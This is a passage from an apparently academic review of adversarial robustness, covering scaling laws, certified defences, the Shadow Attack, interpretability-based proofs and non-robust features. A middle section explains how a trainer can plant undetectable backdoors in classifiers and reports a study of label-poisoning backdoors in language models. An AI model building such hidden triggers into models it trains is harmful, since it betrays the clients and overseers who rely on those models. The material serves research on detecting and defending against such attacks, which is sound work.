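These averages include many old networks. The ten most robust CIFAR-10 entries average 93.65 per cent clean accuracy, and the ordinary wide networks that Bunzel uses for comparison get 95 to 96, so the best current methods lose perhaps two points. The true loss may be larger, because the robust networks often had extra data and the ordinary ones did not. Mixing a robust network with an ordinary one can recover some clean accuracy. MixedNUTS does this and reaches 95.19 per cent, but its robust accuracy is four points below the leader's.

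### Scaling laws

Bartoldson and colleagues wanted to know whether scale alone would close the gap. They trained eight sizes of network, from 6 to 316 million weights, on up to 100 million synthetic images of varying quality, and fitted formulas to the results. The simplest formula that takes quality into account is

$$L(N, D) = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + E,$$

where $N$ is the number of weights and $D$ the number of training images. The first term shrinks as the network grows and the second as the data grows. $E$ is what remains with an unlimited supply of both. $B$ and $E$ depend on how closely the synthetic images resemble real ones.

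The fits can guide how to divide extra computing power between a larger network and more training images. With the poorest images, a hundred times more compute should go mostly into a network about 29 times larger, with only 3.5 times as many images. With much better images, the multiples are about 13 and 7. By this standard, the previous record holder was too large for the amount of data used to train it. Bartoldson and colleagues tested this prediction by training a network less than a third of its size with the same compute, and it scored 71.6 per cent, compared with 70.7 for the record holder.

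Robust accuracy is forecast to level off at about 90 per cent, even with unlimited synthetic images indistinguishable from real ones. Reaching the human level would take roughly $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading chips of 2024, whereas the best network took a little over $10^{21}$ operations.

That is an extrapolation across almost nine orders of magnitude, from one family of architectures and one training method on one small dataset. Three different formulas gave similar results, so an accident of curve-fitting is less likely, but a better algorithm could shift the whole curve. The predicted ceiling is more believable than the predicted compute because there is a separate reason to expect a ceiling. If an attack turns a horse into a recognisable picture of something else, a good classifier should no longer answer "horse", and this is scored as an error.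 The close match between the predicted ceiling and the human score of 90.46 per cent may still be partly luck, because few people took part.

### Other norms and larger budgets

The attack used in training determines which attacks a network learns to resist. Under an L-infinity limit of 8/255, an attacker can change all 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image by that amount. This gives an L2 distance of 1.74, more than three times the 0.5 that RobustBench allows on its L2 list. An attacker with an L2 limit of 0.5 can instead change a single number by 127/255, about sixteen times what the L-infinity limit permits. Each attacker can make changes that the other cannot, so training against one leaves gaps in the defence against the other. RobustBench keeps a separate list for each limit, and different networks lead them.

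Mądry and colleagues tested their networks against perturbations both smaller and larger than the maximum used in training. Accuracy against smaller perturbations was at least as high as at the training maximum. For the MNIST network, which was trained with a maximum of 0.3, accuracy dropped sharply just above that value.

They had looked inside this network, which was small enough to read, and what they found suggests why. Only 3 of the 32 filters in the first layer did anything, and each had a single non-zero weight. Each of them therefore computed

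$$\max(0,\; \alpha x - \beta)$$

for every pixel $x$, which removes anything dark and keeps a rescaled copy of anything bright. Suppose the cut-off is at a brightness of 0.35. An attacker with a budget of 0.3 can raise a black pixel to 0.3, and the filter turns it back to black. With a budget of 0.4, the change gets through. Training had found a trick that suits black-and-white digits and a particular budget.

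Mądry and colleagues built the same modifications into a network by hand, without adversarial training, and PGD fooled it on every test image. Their description of the filters was accurate but incomplete, since robustness evidently also depended on something else in the trained weights.

Some of the MNIST network's apparent robustness to L2 changes may be gradient masking caused by the same filters. The network had good accuracy even at an L2 distance of 4.5, where the changes are large enough to confuse people. But the slope of the filter is zero for any pixel below the cut-off, so the gradient that PGD follows doesn't reflect the effect of a much larger change to that pixel. Gilmer's group fooled the same network without using gradients, by drawing lines across the digits.

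Adversarially trained networks can do worse than ordinary ones on image changes that no attacker chose. In a test reproduced on Ecosyste.ms, which used 1,000 CIFAR-10 images with heavy artificial fog, an ordinary network classified 74.4 per cent correctly, while three networks trained against L-infinity attacks managed 38.8, 31.1 and 22.0 per cent. Adversarial training does help on average across the noise, blur and weather effects in the same collection. On the full set, one strong L-infinity network scored 82.8 per cent and its L2 counterpart 88.2, against 73.5 for an ordinary network. Still, a network's score against attacks at 8/255 doesn't show that it will work in fog.

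### The comparison with ciphers

Nobody has proved the standard ciphers unbreakable, but people trust them because cryptographers have attacked the published designs for years and failed. Adversarial training has a similar record. Mądry and colleagues released their code and invited attacks on their networks. In late 2020, RobustBench listed a CIFAR-10 network from their paper at 44.0 per cent accuracy under AutoAttack. The paper had reported 45.8 per cent for a near-identical network, so three years of better attacks had lowered the figure by less than two percentage points. Four other defences on the same list scored between 0 and 1.4 per cent. The automated search by Yao's group hardly improved on AutoAttack against adversarially trained networks.

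The reported accuracy of adversarially trained networks has held up, but the networks are still not secure. The original network fails on more than half of attacked images, and the best one on CIFAR-10 fails on 26 per cent. Cryptographers would abandon a cipher if an attacker could read a quarter of the messages. The record is still useful after the failure of so many other defences, because it is good evidence that a reported accuracy of 74 per cent is not really 5 per cent.

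Mądry and colleagues compare their assumption that attackers use only gradients to cryptographers' assumption that attackers have limited computing power. Cryptographers rely on problems that many people have tried and failed to solve efficiently. Mądry and colleagues base their assumption on the fact that nearly everyone in machine learning optimises with gradients, but they concede that the field does not thoroughly understand how hard its problems are. Their defence also assumes a perturbation budget, which has no counterpart in a cipher's defences and which an attacker can exceed by making a bigger change.

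Adversarial training produces a different network for each dataset, architecture and budget, so each new network needs its own tests. A cipher, by contrast, is one fixed algorithm, and every failed attack on it benefits everyone who uses it. Ten years of attacks on CIFAR-10 classifiers provide some evidence about adversarial training as a method, but rather little about a malware detector that a company trained with it last week. Small changes to the method can also affect the result greatly. Replacing seven small attack steps with one large step reduced robust accuracy from 46 per cent to zero.

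Cipher designers also choose every operation and know its purpose. When an attack fails, a cryptanalyst can often work out which operation stopped it and how much stronger the attack would have to be. Nobody chose the weights of an adversarially trained network. Its gradients tend to look more meaningful to people than those of an ordinary network, but no one can yet use them to predict which attack would succeed next. Mądry and colleagues came closest with MNIST, where they could see the cut-off that stopped the attack and roughly how strong an attack would overcome it. Nobody has a comparable explanation of what makes the leading CIFAR-10 network, with its hundreds of millions of weights, resist certain attacks.

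## Proving that no small change can alter the output

However long an adversarially trained network holds out, a stronger attack may still succeed where PGD failed. A certified defence rules this out for particular images, with a mathematical guarantee that no change within the budget alters the answer. For any one classifier, proofs and attacks therefore bracket the true figure:

$$\text{certified accuracy} \;\le\; \text{true robust accuracy} \;\le\; \text{accuracy under attack}.$$

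Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the classifier gets right and for which the guarantee covers the whole budget.

### Randomised smoothing

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, do not certify the original network $f$. They use it to build a new classifier $g$, which adds random noise to the image many times and takes a majority vote:

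$$g(x) = \arg\max_c \; P\big(f(x+\eta) = c\big), \qquad \eta \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I).$$

Every number in the image gets its own Gaussian (bell-curve) noise with standard deviation $\sigma$. Nobody can compute these probabilities exactly for a neural network, so the program estimates them by sampling. It first classifies 100 noisy copies to guess which class will win. It then classifies 100,000 fresh copies, counts the votes for that class, and works out a lower bound $p$ on the class's true probability that holds with 99.9 per cent confidence. If $p$ is above one half, no change with an L2 length below

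$$R = \sigma\, \Phi^{-1}(p)$$

can alter the majority vote. Otherwise the program abstains. Here $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. Its value at 0.9 is about 1.28, because 90 per cent of a bell curve lies below 1.28 standard deviations above the mean.

Suppose $\sigma$ is 0.5 and the network labels 90,300 of the 100,000 copies "cat". The lower bound is then about 0.9, and the radius is 0.5 × 1.28 = 0.64, with pixel values on a scale from 0 to 1. Within that radius, an attacker could change a single value by 163 out of 255, or a thousand values by about 5 each, and the vote would still go to "cat".

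The proof starts from the fact that shifting the image by $\delta$ shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies by the same amount. If the shift is small compared with $\sigma$, the old and new clouds mostly overlap, so the vote cannot change much. The most it can change depends on where the network's boundary lies. In the worst case, the boundary is a flat plane at right angles to the shift, with exactly 90 per cent of the original cloud on the "cat" side. After the shift, the vote for "cat" is

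$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \frac{\|\delta\|_2}{\sigma}\right).$$

A shift of 0.3 lowers it from 90 to 75 per cent, and a shift of 0.64 lowers it to 50 per cent, where the guarantee ends.

The proof covers the worst network that could have produced those votes, so it doesn't depend on any other facts about the real one. The theorem holds whether $f$ is a neural network, a lookup table or a random function, and the person who runs the program needs only $f$'s answers. Cohen and colleagues also proved that 0.64 is the largest radius anyone can certify from the vote without knowing something else about the network.

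Athalye's group beat several random defences by averaging over the randomness, but that doesn't help against smoothing because the guarantee already concerns the average.

Smoothing works well only if the network can classify noisy images, so Cohen and colleagues trained theirs on images with the same noise. More noise allows larger radii but hides more of the image. The table gives their ImageNet results as percentages, using the best noise level they tried for each radius.

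| L2 radius | Noise $\sigma$ | Accuracy on unaltered images | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 67 | 49 |
| 1.0 | 0.50 | 57 | 37 |
| 2.0 | 0.50 | 57 | 19 |
| 3.0 | 1.00 | 44 | 12 |

These results date from 2019, when smoothing was the only certified defence that anyone had made work on full-size ImageNet images, and should not be read as today's limit. Each certificate took 110 seconds. A plain prediction from 100 noisy copies took 0.15 seconds, but the program abstained on 12 per cent of images, and an attacker could force many more abstentions by pushing the vote close to a tie. The number of samples also limits the radius. Even if all 100,000 copies get the same label, the lower bound on that label's probability is about 0.99993, which gives a radius of 3.8$\sigma$.

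These figures are hard to compare with the empirical ones. The leading ImageNet network on RobustBench has 59.68 per cent accuracy under attack, but that is for an L-infinity budget of 4/255, while the radii in the table are L2 distances. If the attacker changes all 150,528 numbers in a standard 224 × 224 colour image by 4/255, the L2 distance is about 6.1, twice the largest radius in the table. CIFAR-10 allows a closer comparison. At 4/255, the certified classifier that Tramèr cited in 2021 had about half the robust accuracy of the best adversarially trained one. Some of that gap may come from the limits of the proofs, since a network may be more robust than anyone can prove.

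### Proofs that use every weight

Other methods certify the network itself, and they need all its weights. Interval bound propagation is the simplest. It starts with the range that each pixel can take within the budget and computes, layer by layer, a range that is sure to contain each unit's activation. If a layer computes $Wx + b$, and its inputs lie within $r$ of the midpoints $m$, then its outputs lie within

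$$Wm + b \;\pm\; |W|\,r,$$

where $|W|$ is the matrix of absolute weights. If the lowest possible score of the right class is still above the highest possible score of every other class, no allowed change can alter the answer.

The ranges are often too wide. Suppose a pixel can lie between 0.4 and 0.6, two units both copy it, and a third subtracts one copy from the other. The true result is always 0. But the method keeps a separate range for each unit and doesn't track that the two copies are always equal, so it puts the result between −0.2 and 0.2. Over many layers this excess width can grow until the method can't certify images that are safe. A designer can train a network to keep its ranges narrow, but this constrains the network. Cohen and colleagues cite a rival group's remark that its own certifiable networks were often so constrained that many weights became zero.

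Exact verification determines, without approximation, whether any change within the budget can alter the output. Many networks use units that pass on a positive input unchanged (the unit is "on") and replace a negative one with zero (it is "off"). Once the state of every unit is fixed, the network is a linear function, which a verifier can check exactly. If changes within the budget could switch 30 units on or off, there are up to $2^{30}$ combinations, about a billion. Verifiers can discard most of them early, but the worst case grows exponentially with the number of such units. According to Cohen and colleagues, no exact method had handled a network with more than about 100,000 activations as of 2019, and the networks that had been verified were trained in ways that limited what they could learn. Verifiers have improved a great deal since, but researchers still cannot apply them to the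 largest models.

Neither smoothing, which uses none of the network's weights, nor exact verification, which uses all of them, produces an explanation. An interval calculation might show that a unit's activation stays between 1.2 and 1.9 for every allowed change to a photograph. Nobody has to know what the unit responds to, because the arithmetic is the same whether it responds to fur, wheels or nothing recognisable.

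### What a certificate leaves out

A certificate covers only changes inside the norm ball. Adding 0.05 to every number in an ImageNet picture makes it only slightly brighter, but its L2 distance from the original is more than 19.

Ghiasi and colleagues built their Shadow Attack on this gap in *Breaking certified defenses* (2020). The attack looks for a change that is large in norm but hard to notice. As *Opportunities and Challenges in Deep Learning Adversarial Robustness* (2020) describes, it combines the usual loss with three penalties. For a wrong label $\bar y$, the attacker can minimise

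$$L(\theta, x+\delta, \bar y) + \lambda_c\, C(\delta) + \lambda_{tv}\, TV(\delta) + \lambda_s\, \mathrm{Dissim}(\delta).$$

The first penalty limits changes in colour, the second keeps the change smooth from pixel to pixel, and the third makes the red, green and blue channels change by similar amounts. The result looks like a faint shadow across the picture. The change moves the image far from the original, into a region where the classifier gives the wrong label to all nearby images, so the defence certifies the wrong label.

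That certificate is valid, because small changes to the altered image would not change the label the classifier gives it. Ghiasi and colleagues accept this and warn only against taking a certificate as a sign that the label is correct. A classifier that labels every image "cat" would receive a certificate of unlimited radius for each one. Researchers can exclude wrong answers from certified accuracy because they know the correct labels of their test images, but an operator who receives a new image does not know its correct label.

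If the received image has a certificate with a radius of 0.64, the operator can conclude only that the unaltered image would have received the same label if any attacker moved it by less than 0.64. The proof does not show that an attacker stayed within that limit.

### Backdoors that testing cannot find

The previous guarantees take the network as given. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) considers the case where the attacker trained the network. In its example, a bank pays an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company delivers an accurate classifier but keeps a secret key. With the key, it can get any application approved by changing a few details, such as the last digits of the amount requested. The bank wants to find out whether the classifier has such a backdoor.

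The first construction uses digital signatures. Only the holder of a secret signing key can feasibly produce a valid signature for any message, but anyone with the matching public key can check it. The company adds a signature checker that runs alongside the honest classifier. It treats part of each application as a message and some of the low-order digits as a possible signature. If the signature is valid, the checker outputs whatever the company wants; otherwise, the output is the honest classifier's answer.

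Ordinary applications practically never contain a valid signature. If one bit pattern in $2^{128}$ were valid, testing them all at a billion a second would take around $10^{22}$ years. A cleverer search would not help, because finding an input on which the two classifiers differ means forging a signature. The construction assumes only that there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute and infeasible to reverse. Most of modern cryptography depends on the same assumption.

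Query access alone cannot certify that a given classifier is robust. Suppose a tester submits inputs to a perfectly robust classifier $h$, sees only the answers, and certifies it. If the company had instead delivered $\tilde h$, the same classifier with a backdoor that gives every input a nearby adversarial example, the tester would almost certainly have seen the same answers and issued the same certificate. A tester cautious enough to reject $\tilde h$ would also have to reject $h$.

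Smoothing avoids this problem by replacing the classifier $f$ with $g$, the majority vote over noisy copies. The certificate applies only to $g$, and $f$ may well contain a backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues analyse a similar procedure and show that it neutralises any backdoor triggered by changes much smaller than the noise. But a company that knows how much noise the bank will add can design the backdoor to respond to larger changes.

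A bank with the weights would have a better chance against this construction, because Goldwasser and colleagues do not try to hide the checker. But reading the code would reveal only that a checker exists, and finding an input that triggers it would still require a forgery. Retraining might not remove the backdoor either. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that anyone can rewrite a network so that it gives the same answers but all its weight gradients are zero, so further gradient descent leaves it unchanged.

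Their second construction hides the backdoor from someone who can read everything. It applies to a simple kind of network with one hidden layer,

$$h(x) = \mathrm{sign}\Big(\sum_i w_i \cos\big(2\pi(\langle g_i, x\rangle + b_i)\big)\Big),$$

in which the trainer draws $g_i$ and $b_i$ at random and learns only the output weights $w_i$. A dishonest trainer picks a secret vector $k$ and draws each $g_i$ so that $\langle g_i, k\rangle$ is close to a whole number plus one half. Adding $k$ to any input then moves every cosine by half a turn. Since $\cos(\theta + \pi) = -\cos\theta$, every term changes sign, and so does the answer. The trainer has used the right data and the right algorithm and has tampered only with the random numbers. Telling the rigged numbers from honest ones is as hard as certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions), on which cryptographers base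 codes meant to withstand quantum computers.

The proof shows that no efficient method of inspecting the weights can detect the backdoor, including any that interpretability researchers may invent. However, *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) points out that the proof covers only single-layer networks whose weights come from a known random distribution. Anyone who sees one input before and after the change can also steal the backdoor by subtracting one version from the other to find $k$. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) makes a stronger claim, that deep networks can have backdoors no algorithm can detect, however much computing power it has.

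Many attackers can't choose the weights or the random numbers and can only add mislabelled examples to the training data. In *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, Kaneko (2026) proves that a backdoor planted through labels alone cannot have this kind of secrecy. If training on a set of labelled examples teaches the model which inputs are triggers, a defender with as many examples can learn the same rule by running the same training. If the rule is too hard to learn, the attacker cannot plant it either. In tests on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights, attacker and defender could both learn a rule that depended on one secret position, but both did no better than chance with a cryptographically hard rule.

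Kaneko's proof assumes that the defender has the weights and a representative set of labelled triggers, which may be hard to get before an attack. The serious cases are therefore models whose training somebody else controlled. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that a client could supply the random numbers for training and demand a cryptographic proof that the trainer used them. This would work only if the client specifies the whole training procedure and pays the trainer only for computing.

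### Shorter proofs from a better explanation

None of the proofs so far has used an explanation of the network. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tried to use one in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. They trained 151 small transformers, each from a different random start, to read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. Each model had little more than one attention layer, which sets how much each item in the input counts towards the output. Their average accuracy was 99.92 per cent.

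Gross and colleagues worked out how the models do it. The attention on a number grows by a factor of about 3.4 each time the number goes up by one, so 50 gets about 480 times as much attention as 45. The model then copies whatever it attends to. The order of the numbers hardly matters.

Each of their proofs has two parts. One is a program $C$ that takes a model's weights and returns a number. The other is a mathematical argument that, for any model $M$ of this type, the number is never higher than the true accuracy:

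$$C(M) \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_{t}\big[\mathbf{1}(M(t) = \max t)\big],$$

where $t$ is a random sequence of four numbers. Gross and colleagues measure the length of a proof by the arithmetic operations that the program needs. The longest proof runs the model on all 16.8 million sequences and gets the exact accuracy. A program that always returns zero is the shortest, and useless. They wrote 102 proof strategies, most of them between these extremes.

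The first shortcut uses the fact that the model's attention computes a weighted average. In the sequence 17, 50, 3, 20, for example, the effect of having both 17 and 3 lies between the effects of two 17s and two 3s. If the model is right on all the simpler sequences of this kind, it must be right on the original, so the program only has to check sequences with at most three different numbers.

The explanation itself can reduce the computation further. Since small numbers get so little attention, the program can group all sufficiently small ones and calculate as if the most harmful of them were present. Gross and colleagues do this with everything they cannot explain, setting it to the value that would reduce accuracy most. The table shows four of the results, averaged over the 151 models.

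| Proof | Operations (approximate) | Guaranteed accuracy (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| Run every sequence | 140 trillion | 99.9 |
| Check simpler sequences only | 34 million | 95.3 |
| Also group the small numbers | 2 million | 70.2 |
| The same, without the averaging trick | 2 million | 34.9 |

The averaging trick uses an understanding of the network to tighten a bound without lengthening the proof. Suppose a score is the sum of two terms that both depend on the same number. For one value of that number the terms are 10 and −9, and for another they are −10 and 11, so the sum is always 1. A program that saves time by finding each term's minimum separately gets a lower bound of −10 − 9 = −19. If one term varies mainly with the shared number, the program can first move that term's average for each value of the number into the other term, which gives a bound at or near 1. Gross and colleagues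 knew from their analysis which terms varied in this way, and the trick doubled the guaranteed accuracy.

They also tested whether a more accurate explanation gives a better bound. Some proofs replace the table of attention scores with a single pattern, in which larger numbers get more attention. Where this pattern fitted a model more closely, proofs of the same length tended to guarantee higher accuracy. In the group of proofs with the clearest trend, closeness of fit accounted for about 41 per cent of the variation. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) therefore treats compact proofs as a way to grade any explanation of a network's mechanism. Researchers turn the explanation into a proof and see how short the proof is and how much it guarantees. The proof has to account for the inputs on which the explanation fails, which a set of favourable examples would leave out.

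The main obstacle is what Gross and colleagues call compounding structureless errors. They approximated several matrices that the model multiplies together, each with a small error. In the real model the errors mostly cancel, but the program cannot establish this. Its error bound must therefore cover the worst case, in which the errors add up, and is orders of magnitude too large. The guaranteed accuracy then drops to almost nothing. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors cancel, which would limit the method however good interpretability becomes. If so, deeper networks should be harder to prove things about, because errors can build up over more layers. They also could not shorten the part of the proof about copying, and they learned nothing surprising about the models from the proofs.

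These bounds guarantee average accuracy, not robustness. With a bound of 95.3 per cent, the model could still get nearly 800,000 of the 16.8 million sequences wrong, and an attacker who can choose the input needs only one of them. The general form of the theorem allows other measures of performance, but Gross and colleagues proved bounds only for accuracy on uniformly random sequences.

### Circuits with guarantees

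Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, use verification to check an explanation instead of using an explanation to shorten a proof. A circuit that passes tests on a sample of inputs may stop matching the network after a tiny change to any of them. Hadad and colleagues require the circuit $C$ to match the whole network $G$ on every input in a region $Z$ around the sample:

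$$\|f_C(z) - f_G(z)\| \le \delta \quad \text{for all } z \in Z,$$

with everything outside the circuit fixed at a constant such as zero. To check this, they join the network and a copy of the circuit into one larger network with a shared input, and ask a standard verifier to bound the difference between the two outputs. Their algorithm starts with the full network and removes components one at a time, but only when the verifier can prove that the smaller circuit still matches.

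They compared this with the same algorithm using sampled inputs, on small image classifiers. On CIFAR-10, only 46.5 per cent of the sampled circuits matched the network throughout the region. The figures were 27.6 per cent for traffic signs, 19.2 per cent for MNIST and 9.5 per cent for a set of runway images. All the proven circuits matched, as they must by construction, and they were only slightly larger, averaging 19.2 filters on CIFAR-10 instead of 16.5. But finding a proven circuit on CIFAR-10 took about 50 minutes, compared with a quarter of a second for a sampled one.

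More than one circuit can be guaranteed to match the same network, so the guarantee does not settle what the mechanism is. Hadad and colleagues give a toy network of six components whose combined output always equals its second input, $x_2$. The components combine by exclusive or, so two equal values cancel. One circuit is a single component that passes on $x_2$. Another combines $x_1$ with "$x_1$ exclusive or $x_2$", which also gives $x_2$. Both circuits match the network on every possible input, but they describe different computations. Hadad and colleagues prefer the smallest matching circuit, and prove when their algorithms can find it or come close.

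The guarantee also does not make the network robust. If a small change turns the network's answer from "stop sign" to "speed limit", a faithful circuit is guaranteed to reproduce that mistake to within $\delta$, which helps researchers who want to study it.

Verifiers cannot yet handle whole language models, so Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, verify one layer at a time. They ask how far a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction can drift from the real activations when a sentence is reworded. They first tested this with ordinary attacks. In the worst layer of GPT-2, replacing a single word with a synonym left roughly 8 or 9 of the autoencoder's 20 most active features unchanged. When another model rephrased the whole sentence, about 2 of the 20 remained. The autoencoders for newer models lost fewer features, but still many.

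Ladner and Althoff then retrained one GPT-2 autoencoder to make it easier to verify, which reduced the proven limit on its error by about 90 per cent. But only 2 or 3 of the top 20 features could be proven to survive every change in the region they checked. Some of this instability may come from GPT-2 itself, since its predicted next word changed in 21 per cent of the tests that replaced one word with a synonym. If so, a faithful description of its activations should change too. To certify the whole model, they would need the range of outputs proven for each layer to fit inside the range of inputs checked for the next. At the layer whose autoencoder they retrained, the range they could check was about five times too small.

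## Features that predict well but break under small changes

A certificate shows whether a small change can alter a network's answer, but it doesn't explain why so many networks are vulnerable to small changes. Goodfellow's group had attributed this to the nearly linear behaviour of networks. In 2018 and 2019, Mądry's group at MIT looked for the cause in the data. In their view, ordinary images contain patterns that predict the label well but that an attacker can reverse with a tiny change. Networks learn to use these patterns because training rewards accuracy.

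### A problem in which accuracy costs robustness

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, invented a classification problem simple enough to solve on paper. The label $y$ is +1 or −1 with equal probability. One strong feature usually equals the label, and $d$ weak features lean very slightly towards it:

$$x_1 = \begin{cases} +y & \text{with probability } p \\ -y & \text{with probability } 1-p \end{cases} \qquad x_2, \dots, x_{d+1} \sim \mathcal{N}(\eta y, 1).$$

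Suppose $p$ is 0.95, there are 10,000 weak features, and $\eta$ is 0.03. A single weak feature's sign matches the label only 51.2 per cent of the time. But averaging all 10,000 leaves the mean at $0.03y$ and shrinks the standard deviation from 1 to 0.01. The average is typically three standard deviations from zero on the correct side, so its sign is right about 99.9 per cent of the time. A classifier trained for accuracy will rely on it rather than on the strong feature.

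An attacker with an L-infinity budget of 0.06 can shift every weak feature by 0.06 against the label. Their mean moves from $0.03y$ to $-0.03y$, so averaging them gives the wrong label 99.9 per cent of the time. The same shift only moves the strong feature from 1 to 0.94. A classifier that uses only the strong feature gets 95 per cent right, with or without an attacker.

No cleverer classifier can have both. Tsipras and colleagues proved that if a classifier gets at least $1-\delta$ of ordinary inputs right, then

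$$\text{robust accuracy} \le \frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta.$$

Here the fraction is 19, so a classifier with 99 per cent accuracy on ordinary inputs has at most 19 per cent accuracy under attack, and one with 96 per cent has at most 76 per cent.

The limit comes from the 5 per cent of inputs whose strong feature is wrong. To reach 99 per cent accuracy, the classifier must follow the weak features in at least four out of five of these cases. If an attacker takes an input whose strong feature is right and reverses the weak ones, the result looks like one of those contradictory inputs from the other class. The classifier then follows the weak features at least four times in five and gets the answer wrong. Under attack, it can therefore be right on at most a fifth of the 95 per cent of inputs whose strong feature is right, which is 19 per cent of all inputs. More training data cannot help, because the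 conflict is in the distribution itself.

Real datasets showed a similar pattern. With few training images, adversarial training raised accuracy on unaltered images, most clearly on MNIST. The attacked images probably served as extra examples. With more training images the benefit shrank, and eventually the adversarially trained networks became less accurate than the ordinary ones.

### Whether real images force the same choice

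The attacker in the toy problem can change which class an input most likely belongs to. If an input has a strong feature of +1 and a weak average of −0.03, the odds that it belongs to class −1 are more than three million to one. The right answer is still +1 only because the input came from that class before the attack. *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (2018) objects that these are not proper adversarial examples under its own definition, though it accepts that other definitions may lead to other conclusions. This is less of a problem with photographs, because people still see a dog in the attacked picture.

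*A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) concludes that the trade-off between accuracy and robustness is not intrinsic to image classification. In the standard test sets, images from different classes are rarely close to each other, so a classifier should be able to label the images correctly even after small changes to them.

A perfect classifier may well exist, but that doesn't help a network that never finds it. Tsipras and colleagues had already acknowledged that one might exist while networks kept relying on brittle features. The toy problem also seems to exaggerate the trade-off between clean and robust accuracy for real images, since extra training data has raised both on CIFAR-10.

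### Useful, robust and non-robust features

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, carried the idea over to real images. They define a feature as any function $f$ that turns an image into a number, scaled to have a mean of zero and a variance of one. With two classes labelled +1 and −1, a feature is useful if it correlates with the label, and robustly useful if it still does after the worst allowed change:

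$$\mathbb{E}\big[y\, f(x)\big] \ge \rho > 0, \qquad \mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\delta \in \Delta} y\, f(x+\delta)\Big] \ge \gamma > 0.$$

A non-robust feature passes the first test and fails the second.

In the toy problem, the strong feature has a usefulness of 0.90, which falls to 0.84 under attack. The average of the weak features starts higher, at 0.95, but falls to −0.95. *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features* (Goh, 2019) shows that for any linear feature, this drop equals the attack budget times the feature's sensitivity. The strong feature has a sensitivity of 1, so it loses 0.06. Scaling the average to a variance of one multiplies its sensitivity by about 32, so it loses 1.90.

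Ilyas and colleagues also calculated how adversarial training changes the use of such features in a case where the two classes are bell-shaped clouds on either side of zero. The most accurate classifier weights each direction by its mean divided by its variance. Suppose one direction has a mean of 1 and a variance of 1, and another has a mean of 0.1 and a variance of 0.01. The second gets ten times the weight, although an attacker can reverse it with a tenth of the effort. In a slightly simplified version of the problem, adversarial training with a small L2 budget has the same effect as replacing each variance $\sigma^2$ with

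$$\frac{\sigma^2}{2} + \frac{1}{\lambda} + \sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2}{\lambda} + \frac{\sigma^4}{4}},$$

where $1/\lambda$ grows with the budget. If $1/\lambda$ is 0.1, the two variances become about 1.19 and 0.14, and the weights become 0.84 and 0.73. The fragile direction still counts, but it no longer dominates.

### Training on images that look mislabelled

Nobody can list the features of a photograph and delete the fragile ones. Ilyas and colleagues used an adversarially trained network as a filter instead. For each CIFAR-10 training image $x$, they started from a different, randomly chosen image and adjusted its pixels until the network's last hidden layer responded as it did to $x$:

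$$\min_{x_r} \|g(x_r) - g(x)\|_2,$$

where $g$ gives that layer's activations. The new image $x_r$ kept the label of $x$. Whatever the network ignored came from the random starting image, so it had nothing to do with the label. They then trained a fresh network on these images in the ordinary way, without any attacks. As a control, they built a second dataset with an ordinary network as the filter. The table gives accuracy on the original test images, in per cent.

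| Training | Unaltered | L2 attack of 0.25 | L2 attack of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.3 | 4.5 | 0.0 |
| Adversarial | 90.8 | 82.5 | 70.9 |
| Ordinary, on the robust dataset | 85.4 | 48.2 | 21.9 |
| Ordinary, on the non-robust dataset | 87.7 | 0.8 | 0.0 |

The network trained on the robust dataset was somewhat robust, even though its training included no attacks. Ordinary training therefore does not always produce a fragile network, and the data must be part of the cause of fragility. But at the larger perturbation budget, the network had less than a third of the robustness that adversarial training produced, so the data may not be the whole cause.

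In the second and better-known experiment, Ilyas and colleagues used PGD on an ordinary network to push each training image towards another class, with an L2 budget of 0.5, and relabelled it as that class. In one version, every class had a fixed target, so they perturbed each picture of a dog, for example, very slightly towards "frog" and labelled it "frog". To a person, every label in this dataset is wrong. A network that learned from the visible animals would call real dogs frogs and get nearly every test image wrong.

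The network classified 43.7 per cent of the real pictures correctly, where guessing would get 10 per cent. When the target class was chosen at random, it got 63.3 per cent right. On photographs of nine groups of animals from ImageNet, the corresponding figures were 64.4 and 87.9 per cent. The perturbations towards "frog" must therefore contain something that real pictures of frogs also contain.

This would also explain why adversarial examples transfer. Two networks trained on the same kind of data tend to learn the same fragile features, and a perturbation that reverses such a feature fools both. Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on the fixed-target dataset. The architectures that learned most from it were also fooled most often by the original network's adversarial examples.

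### Leaks, bugs and copied mistakes

In August 2019 the online journal Distill published six comments on the paper, with replies by its authors. In one of them, *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) suspected that the perturbations contained weak traces of ordinary, robust features. Suppose a feature is +1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and an attacker can move it by 0.1. Random relabelling removes its correlation with the label. The attack then pushes it 0.1 towards whichever label the image received, so the feature becomes weakly correlated with the label again.

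To measure the leak, Goh trained a linear classifier that could use only ten features, all provably robust. On the random-label dataset it reached 23.5 per cent accuracy, so robust features can account for a fair part of the 63.3 per cent. (Goh compares his result with 88 per cent, the figure for the animal photographs.) On the fixed-target dataset it reached 6.8 per cent, which is worse than guessing. Ilyas's group replied that they had designed the fixed-target dataset to rule out such leakage, since its robust features point to the wrong class. Goh agreed that the fixed-target result was better supported.

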